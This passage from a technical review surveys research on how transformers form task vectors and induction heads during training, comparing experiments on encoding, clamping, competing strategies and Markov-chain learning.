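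They tested the method on eight-layer models. After ordinary training, inserting the task vector gave accuracy close to chance. With the added loss, inserting it was almost as accurate as using a prompt full of examples, provided the chosen layer was in the middle or later; layer 1 was too early. Accuracy on normal prompts stayed about the same.

The improvements appeared mainly on prompts unlike those in training. On the whole-number task, the models did much better when the function changed partway through the prompt. Models trained on sine functions also did better when the researchers replaced the sine with a square root, while those trained on linear regression improved only slightly on a quadratic variant. The regression models did worse than before on weights three times the usual size.

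The method also worked on two artificial languages, one generated by hidden Markov models and the other by random finite automata. On the automata, it improved ordinary in-context accuracy only slightly but made the models more robust when some examples had random labels or came from a different automaton.

A strong task vector can therefore be useful without being necessary. Creating compact task vectors in a model that lacked them did not improve its accuracy on normal regression prompts, though it should have if these vectors were the only way to learn from examples.

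### Encoding and decoding appear together

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* compares finished models, so it can't show when during training the vectors form. Han, Song and colleagues tracked a 12-layer model as it trained on a regression task designed to make the timing visible (*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025; first posted December 2024).

Each input has 16 numbers, split into four sets of four, and only one set affects the output in a given prompt. The weights on those four numbers are new in every prompt. A model that works out which set applies has only four unknown weights left and needs about four examples, while a model that doesn't may need up to 16. We can therefore infer which method the model is using from its error after a given number of examples.

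Han and colleagues divide the solution into two parts. In *encoding*, the activations for different tasks (here, different sets of relevant inputs) become separate. In *decoding*, later layers use the encoding to apply the method that fits the task.

The loss fell in steps. Near epoch 10, it dropped abruptly for one set, $B_1$, and by less for the other three, which dropped again near epoch 40. All four sets are equally difficult, so nothing in the data favours $B_1$. The changes in the activations of layer 5 matched these steps:

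| Stage | Activations at layer 5 | How the model predicts | Inserting another set's average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | no clear separation | like a 16-number regression that favours few non-zero weights | not tested |
| Epoch 20 | $B_1$ separate, the other three together | begins to use a four-number regression for $B_1$ | harmful only between the two clusters |
| End of training | all four separate | four-number regression for every set | harmful between any two sets |

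The insertions give causal evidence that the separate activations controlled what the later layers did. At epoch 20, inserting the average activation of $B_3$ while the model processed a $B_2$ prompt changed the error little or not at all, but inserting the average of $B_1$ raised it sharply. At the end of training, inserting the average of any other set raised the error, and inserting the average of the correct set lowered it.

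From this, Han and colleagues conclude that encoding and decoding emerge at the same time and depend on each other. The evidence counts against encoding emerging well before decoding, because the clusters would then have separated while the loss stayed flat, and they did not. But the tests could not have detected decoding that emerged first. While $B_2$ and $B_3$ have the same activations, swapping them changes nothing, even if the later layers could already respond to a difference.

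The order of the steps varied between training runs. In two of three further runs, the loss for one set again followed a different curve from the rest, but in the third, the loss fell together for all four. With six sets instead of four, the model learned one after about 100 epochs and a second after about 200, and did not distinguish the others until about 300. When sets shared some of their inputs, the model separated unrelated groups around epoch 5 but never fully separated the overlapping sets within a group. Natural tasks overlap a lot, so a language model may also keep using one representation for several related tasks.

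It is less clear what happens when the tasks call for different kinds of function. Han and colleagues also trained on a mixture of regression types, but they report heavy overlap between the activations in the main text and clear separation in the appendix. Because these descriptions conflict, the experiment can't be used as evidence either way.

### Task decodability in pretrained models

To look for the same process in language models, Han and colleagues measured how separate the tasks are with a score called *task decodability*. They took 100 activations for each task from one layer and found the ten nearest neighbours of each activation. An activation counts as correctly identified if most of its neighbours belong to the same task as it does, and the score is the share of activations correctly identified.

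The experiments used two families of tasks, with similar-looking prompts within each family. In one, the model must output the first noun of a sentence, or the first verb, pronoun and so on. In the other, it must combine two five-digit binary numbers with an unnamed logical operation, such as AND or XOR. In Llama 3.1 8B, decodability was highest at layer 15 of 32 for the language tasks and layer 13 for the logical ones. Tasks with higher decodability tended to have higher accuracy, and the same was true in Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Inserting the correct task's average activation raised accuracy by up to about 14% for tasks whose activations were well separated. The gain was only about 2% for tasks such as XOR, whose activations overlapped with those from prompts with random answers.

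Fine-tuning showed how far the two parts can come apart:

| Llama 3.1 8B, four examples | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy, parts of speech | Decodability, logic | Accuracy, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

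Han and colleagues emphasise the advantage of training the first ten layers, which they attribute to better encoding. But their other results show that encoding is only part of what limits accuracy. Fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on the logical tasks by 40 percentage points, even though it could not change decodability, which is measured in earlier layers. Naming the part of speech in the prompt made the task almost perfectly decodable but left accuracy at 34.4%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this decodability score is partly an artefact, because the task names themselves make the prompts differ.

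They then applied both measures to saved checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open language model, from step 1,000 to step 500,000. Decodability and few-shot accuracy rose together gradually, without the sudden jumps seen in the small model. These results are averages over a dozen tasks, which could hide sudden changes in individual tasks. The shared rise is also weak evidence that the two are linked, because most abilities improve as a language model trains.

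Adding the decodability score to the Pythia results would still be useful because, unlike the FV score, it does not depend on later layers. If decodability rose well before FV scores did, the delay would be in how the model uses the task representation. The OLMo curves cannot show whether this happens because they include neither FV scores nor induction scores.

### A vector that acts like one example

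*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single example, made by blending the examples in the prompt, rather than like a label that names the task. For "hot → cold, up → down", the blend would pair a mixture of "hot" and "up" with a mixture of "cold" and "down" in the same proportions.

Their mathematical argument concerns transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax, trained on regression prompts with an arrow token between each input and output. They identify a family of weight settings that contains points where the gradient vanishes, so training could stop there. With these weights, the first layer joins each input to its output and, at each arrow, writes a weighted sum of all the examples. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the example inputs and outputs, and $\beta$ holds the weights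 of the sum, the sum consists of $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$, which together form one blended example.

In these models, a further layer then estimates the function from whatever examples it has. Given only the blended one, its estimate is

$$\hat{W} = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^{T} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \hat{W}\mathbf{x} = \big((X\beta)^{T}\mathbf{x}\big)\,Y\beta$$

The term in the large brackets is a single number, so the prediction for any input $\mathbf{x}$ is a multiple of the same vector $Y\beta$. This means $\hat{W}$ has rank one.

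A rank-one estimate from a blended example cannot represent most mappings that swap two things. Suppose that $W$ has rank one and must turn $\mathbf{x}$ into $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ into $\mathbf{x}$, where neither is zero. Both are outputs of $W$, so both are multiples of the same vector, and $\mathbf{y} = c\,\mathbf{x}$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $\mathbf{x} = c\,\mathbf{y} = c^{2}\mathbf{x}$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the two vectors must be identical or exact opposites.

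Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with tasks that run in both directions. In one, the model has to change the case of a letter, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". They compared prompts with ten examples to a task vector inserted into a prompt with none:

| Task | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Upper case to lower case | 1.00 | 0.99 |
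| Either case to the other | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Singular to plural or the reverse | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to Spanish or the reverse | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Copying a letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the case-swapping vector, the model usually produced the right letter, but about half the time it was in the wrong case. Copying and antonyms, the two tasks that resemble the exceptions $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, still worked.

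The pattern fits the prediction, but the rank-one argument can't be strictly true of Llama. If every output were a multiple of one vector, even the upper-case task would fail, because 26 letters need 26 different answers. Llama already encodes the letters, so the vector only has to indicate what to do with them. The single-example idea withstands this objection better than the algebra does. One example, "a → A", is enough to suggest capitalising, but no single example distinguishes "swap the case" from "capitalise". With ten examples, the model can compare the query "D" with the earlier capitals and apply the same change, but a vector that blends the examples doesn't allow that comparison.

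Other results support the looser reading. In the linear models, the inserted vector performed about as well as one real example. In Llama 13B, it beat one real example in four of five groups of tasks. On tasks such as verb forms, it scored 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one real example. This may be because a blend of ten examples is more typical of the task than any one of them. The ICLR version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also describes the vector more loosely, as one example "distilled" from the originals.

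The theory places the vector at the arrow, where *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found none in models trained from scratch. The two results may be compatible, because Dong and colleagues found that adding arrows to the prompt did not reduce the linear model's error, so there is no obvious reason for training to put anything useful there. They show that the blended examples become useful if training randomly deletes some tokens, because the blend then acts as a backup copy.

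Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe the vector as a blend of tasks instead of examples. Among other tasks, they trained small transformers on rolls of three loaded dice. Each sequence came from one die, and the model had to predict the next roll. After enough rolls, the activation at position $t$ was approximately

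$$\mathbf{h}_t \approx \boldsymbol{\mu}_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_k + \boldsymbol{\nu}_{s_t}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ is the average activation at that position, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$ is the task vector of die $k$, and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_{s_t}$ encodes the latest roll. The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and closely follow the probability of each die given the rolls so far. For instance, if one die shows a six half the time, another a tenth of the time, and both are equally likely at first, one six raises the first die's probability to 0.83 and a second six raises it to 0.96. When Yan and colleagues set the coefficients to values of their own choosing, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice.

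This offers another explanation for the case-swapping failure. If Llama has one vector for capitalising and another for lowercasing, a prompt with half its examples of each kind would produce a vector midway between them, and the model would pick the case roughly at random. An accuracy of 0.55 fits both explanations.

### Task encoding without a copying stage

In the regression experiments, task representations form even though there is nothing for an induction head to retrieve. In the whole-number task, only one of the nine functions ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) comes close to copying, because its answer is the query itself. Dice rolls repeat, but the roll that followed the most recent six predicts the next roll no better than any other earlier roll does. An induction head could help in the two artificial languages, where tokens repeat and earlier continuations are informative.

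None of the regression studies looked for induction heads. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* shows the attention pattern of one second-layer head. Each input attends to the output just before it, and each output attends to itself and the previous output. This would let the model update its estimate of the function one example at a time. Han and colleagues removed heads one by one to see which sets of inputs depended on them, but did not test the heads for matching or copying. Dong and colleagues mapped the flow of information in a pretrained model and found that the final arrow token drew on all the example outputs just before the layer where inserting the task vector worked best. Yan and colleagues deliberately examined only activations, not attention.

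One experiment limits the role induction could have played. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes models in which each position could attend only to itself and a few positions before it, with windows as narrow as three tokens. A head restricted this way cannot search a long prompt for a match. These models predicted slightly less well than unrestricted models, but their task vectors were more stable. In a five-layer model, the task encoding faded after the first few examples with full attention but lasted through the prompt with narrow windows.

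Yan and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence about dependence. They trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare ones. With enough rare tasks, the models could also handle tasks absent from training by using statistics of the prompt. For Markov chains, the relevant statistic is how often each state has followed the current one, which induction heads can supply. Activations for these new tasks at first lay mostly in the directions of the task vectors, then moved out of them during training.

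In the fully trained Markov-chain models, the ability to handle new tasks and the ability to recognise common ones were almost independent. Removing the directions used for new tasks erased nearly all of the prompt's benefit on those tasks, but only 2% of its benefit on common ones. Yan and colleagues removed these directions only after training, so whatever supplied the statistics for new tasks may still have helped the models recognise common tasks earlier in training.

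*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* is the only study here that tracked induction and task vectors in the same model. In a model trained on 64 Markov chains, few enough that no induction head formed first, the vectors for different chains began as diffuse clouds and gradually separated into clusters. These models first identify a chain only by how often each state occurs. At that stage, the first layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and has not yet developed the previous-token pattern that induction requires. But inserting the vector from another chain's sequence already made the model predict as if it were reading that other chain. A simple task vector can therefore form before either half of the induction circuit.

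## Whether one circuit helps or delays another in small models

Although some task vectors form without copying, learning to copy could still affect task inference in a model that learns both. If one circuit appears before another in training, at least three relations could produce that order:

- **Helping.** The earlier circuit supplies parts that the later one reuses, or its output gives the later one something to learn from.
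- **Delaying.** The earlier circuit already lowers the loss, which leaves less error to drive the learning of the later one.
- **Merely preceding.** The two develop independently, and one is easier to learn.

To tell these apart, researchers have to intervene while the model trains, either by blocking the earlier circuit or by supplying it ready-made:

| Relation | Later circuit if the earlier one is blocked | Later circuit if the earlier one is supplied |
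|---|---|---|
| Helping | forms later or not at all | forms sooner |
| Delaying | forms sooner | forms later or not at all |
| Merely preceding | no change | no change |

Two circuits might also share one part and compete over another, so blocking a whole circuit would show only the net effect. Circuits are hard to block cleanly in language models. For example, when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying by leaving it out of the loss, they also rewarded the model for avoiding repetition. Small models trained on synthetic tasks allow more precise interventions.

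### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigates why induction heads form so suddenly. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. It read sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters, and had to give the label of the matching image, here 0. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorise them. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, because it had learned only to choose one of the two labels in the prompt. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

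The researchers' method, which they call clamping, has four steps:

1. Divide the induction circuit into separate computations, such as attending to the previous token, matching the query and copying the label.
2. For one or more of these, work out the activations that a perfect version would produce.
3. Train a new model with those activations fixed at the perfect values from the start, and let the rest of the model learn as usual.
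4. Compare the loss curve with that of ordinary training. If the sudden fall remains, the parts still to be learned must depend on one another.

To clamp matching, for example, the researchers fixed a second-layer head's attention at 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. They fixed activations instead of weights because a trained first layer writes its output in directions that depend on its starting weights, so a second layer with different starting weights would first have to learn which directions carry that output.

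A one-number version of their toy model shows why interacting parts produce a plateau. Suppose a circuit works only if three quantities all reach 1, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

Each part learns slowly until the others are in place. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, $a$ grows at 0.9 at first, 90 times as fast, and then approaches 1 smoothly.

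The transformer behaved similarly:

| Clamped from the start | Still to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | writing that token, matching, copying | similar to ordinary training |
| Whole first-layer step | matching, copying | a sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | first-layer step, matching | short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
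| First-layer step and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
| First-layer step and matching | copying | smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first-layer step, matching and copying. Within this circuit, the relation is mutual help.

Adding more image classes or more labels postponed the sudden fall, and clamping also showed which part caused each delay. With the other two parts clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching.

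Giving a model a perfect component can slow its learning, however. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely. The researchers suspect that some of those heads normally help copy labels. Slower learning after an intervention may therefore mean that the intervention displaced something useful, not that one circuit delays another.

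A part of a model can also speed up learning without being necessary for it. When the researchers trained the model with only one active second-layer head, it still learned the task, whichever head they kept, but took longer than with all eight.

In the study, the researchers tested how well the model could copy at each checkpoint of an ordinary run by making the matching step perfect and measuring the loss. Copying seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead clamped matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly. In the ordinary run, copying had little chance to improve until the other parts did. The induction and FV scores in the Pythia results are also measured at checkpoints, so a late rise in the FV score need not mean that FV heads are hard to learn.

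### An early strategy that depends on a later one

In their 2025 study of strategy coopetition (a blend of cooperation and competition), Singh and colleagues trained similar two-layer models on a task with two possible solutions. Each sequence again contained two labelled images and a query from the same class as one of them, but each of the 12,800 classes now kept the same label throughout training. A model could use induction, finding the matching image and copying its label, or it could memorise each class's label and look for that label in the prompt. The researchers call the second strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. It still depends on the context, since accuracy was only 0.08% when the correct label was missing from the prompt.

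Swapping the labels in the prompt shows which strategy a model mostly uses. Suppose class X had label 24 in training and class Y had label 25. Given "X 25 Y 24 X", a model using induction outputs 25, while one using stored labels outputs 24. Early in training, the models mostly used induction. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and after that the models mostly used the stored labels.

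The second layer's heads did nearly the same job throughout, attending to a label and copying it to the output. In the first layer, the label positions initially attended to the image before them, as induction requires, and later attended to themselves. The researchers suggest, but could not directly verify, that the first layer learned to turn each label into something like a typical image of its class. This would let the second layer match the query against either the actual image or the typical one.

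They tested this sharing by swapping weights between checkpoints. Putting the final second layer into any checkpoint after induction had formed hardly changed the model's behaviour. When they kept one checkpoint's first layer and took the rest from later checkpoints, the model still used the earlier checkpoint's strategy. The change in strategy therefore came from the first layer.

To test whether one strategy helps the other develop, which shared parts alone do not show, the researchers trained models on data with random labels, where only induction works. Models trained from scratch were stuck on a long plateau, but models learned induction quickly when their second layer and output weights were taken from the end of the standard run and held fixed. However, the standard run had itself gone through an induction phase, which might have shaped those weights.

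A stricter test removed this problem. The researchers trained a model on data that only the stored-label strategy could solve, and used its second layer and output weights instead. A new model given these weights learned induction only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. The later weights came from a model that copied labels well, so copying ability alone cannot explain the benefit.

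The study's most surprising result is that the strategy that dominates early can depend on parts of the one that later replaces it. The experiment shows that a partly formed stored-label strategy is enough to speed up induction. It is weaker evidence that this happened in the standard run, where the second layer could learn from both strategies at once.

When the researchers switched the model trained only on stored labels to the standard data, induction appeared briefly if they switched early, but never if they switched late. The same strategy can therefore help induction form when the model has partly learned the strategy, but prevent induction once the strategy is fully learned.

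Induction, in turn, made little difference to the stored-label strategy. When the researchers blocked induction by stopping the first layer from attending to the previous token throughout training, the strategy still developed on almost the same schedule. Someone who saw only that induction came first, and that second-layer heads went from one role to the other, could easily have concluded that the later strategy needed induction.

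A toy model reproduces this pattern with four vectors that gradient descent has to learn:

$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

Stars mark the target values, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Induction uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the stored-label strategy uses $d$, $b$ and $c$, so $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which represents competition in the first layer. The vector $d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20 each, which makes $d$ slower to learn. When $\mu$ is positive, induction alone cannot reduce the loss to zero, so the stored-label strategy eventually replaces it.

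If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy should persist. The researchers tried to create this situation by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, instead of another image from the same class. Induction then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

### A simpler solution that may delay induction

Edelman et al. (2024) studied a possible case of delay in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains, mostly ones with two or three states. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself.

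Consider the sequence

$$\text{A A A B B B A A A A B B}$$

A model could predict the next state in three ways:

| Method | What it uses | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Frequency | 5 of the 12 states are B | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 |
| Induction | B followed 3 of the 4 earlier Bs | (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.67 |

The induction estimate adds one imaginary transition to each state, which is the best correction when all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The frequency method favours A because A is more common overall, while induction favours B because this chain tends to stay in its current state.

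The transformers used these methods in the order the table lists them. The loss fell quickly to the level of the frequency method, stayed there for a long time and then fell sharply as the induction circuit formed. On sequences where the next state depends on the last two, the transformers went through one more stage, using single frequencies, then pairs, then triples.

To find out whether the frequency solution slowed the model down, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that frequencies were useless. In a two-state chain, this happens when both states have the same probability $a$ of repeating:

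$$\mathcal{P} = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1-a \\ 1-a & a \end{pmatrix}$$

Both states are then equally common in the long run, whatever $a$ is. Models trained on such chains learned induction much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

This suggests delay, and the paper says that the simpler solution "may" delay the better one. But besides removing the simpler solution, the special chains may be better training data for induction. In the paper's simplified linear model, the first training step on ordinary chains pushes the first layer towards the current state instead of the previous one, which favours the frequency solution. On the special chains, that push disappears, and the second layer's first update strengthens only the matching of identical states. On ordinary chains, that update also strengthens other pairings, about a quarter as much. A cleaner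 test would keep the data the same and block the frequency solution inside the model.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect a plateau. It proves that, for a simplified transformer in the limit of long sequences and large weights, the gradient almost vanishes at solutions that use too little of the preceding text. A model that reaches such a solution will leave it slowly. The proof does not show that a model that avoided it would reach induction sooner, since the model could get stuck elsewhere.

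The frequency solution may even help the induction circuit form in one respect. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* analyses a simplified two-layer model at this plateau, where several paths through the network produce the same frequency estimate. One path runs from the first attention layer straight to the output. The final induction circuit does not use this path, but it is the main early push for the first layer to attend to the previous state.

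A slight regularity in random chains pushes the model to attend to the previous state. With ten states, a chain returns to the same state after two steps about 10.8% of the time on average, instead of 10%, so the state before the current one is a slightly better guess for the next state than a random one. The researchers removed this regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. Attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, so it started more slowly, but the induction circuit still formed.

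When Muşat and colleagues held everything outside the induction circuit at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner, so they found no such help. The two results are compatible because their randomly drawn items and labels contain no comparable regularity, and whether a discarded part helps can depend on the data.

### A race between induction and task recognition

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* also offers the closest comparison with task inference. The researchers explain its threshold of about 94 training chains, below which task recognition develops without induction heads forming first, as the result of a race. Suppose the prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions:

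$$\hat{p} = \vartheta\,\hat{p}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{p}_b$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever circuit $a$ gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit $b$. The training signal for $b$ is multiplied by $1-\vartheta$, so at $\vartheta = 0.9$ only a tenth of it remains. A small early lead can therefore grow until the slower circuit hardly learns, even if that circuit would eventually have been better. Near the threshold, models that differed only in their random seed either formed induction heads early or still lacked them after 50,000 iterations.

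Two interventions support this account. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention, without changing the model's computation, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which made task recognition easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. In both cases, models that would normally have learned induction first learned to recognise the chain without that earlier step.

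In these models, induction and task recognition compete early in training. With more chains, task recognition eventually replaces induction, but the interventions do not show whether induction, once formed, speeds up or delays task recognition. Testing this would require blocking induction in a model trained on, for example, 1,000 chains and measuring when task recognition appears. The block would have to act on the second layer because the full task-recognition circuit also attends to the previous state.

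### From small circuits to function vector heads

None of these experiments measured function vectors. In both studies by Singh and colleagues, the correct label was always in the training prompts, so the models never had to produce an answer they could not copy. Like the three-stage task-inference circuit, the stored-label strategy uses memorised knowledge, but only to choose between two labels in the prompt. Edelman and colleagues compared induction with a simpler alternative, not a more abstract one. The models also had only two layers, which left little room for circuits to develop without competing. A language model with hundreds of heads may have less need to give up one circuit for another.

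The 2025 study's methods carry over better than its findings. In that study, the second-layer heads changed roles mainly because the first layer's output to them changed. Something similar could have happened to the heads in Pythia whose induction scores fell while their FV scores rose. Researchers could test this by putting such a head's late weights into an early checkpoint, and its early weights into a late one, to see which scores depend on the head's own weights. Other induction heads in the same models kept their scores, so a general loss of previous-token information cannot fully explain the change.

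Clamping could test more directly whether induction heads help FV heads emerge. The perfect attention pattern of an induction head is easy to specify for any text with repeated tokens, although nobody can yet specify the perfect output of an FV head. Researchers could clamp a few heads to that pattern from the first step of training and measure whether FV scores, or accuracy on prompts that don't contain the answer, rise sooner.

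A less intrusive option is to reweight the training data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained models with the same initialization and data order, but gave induction examples extra weight during different short windows of training. In the most sensitive windows, this made induction heads form as early as step 5,000. The study tracked only induction, not task inference.
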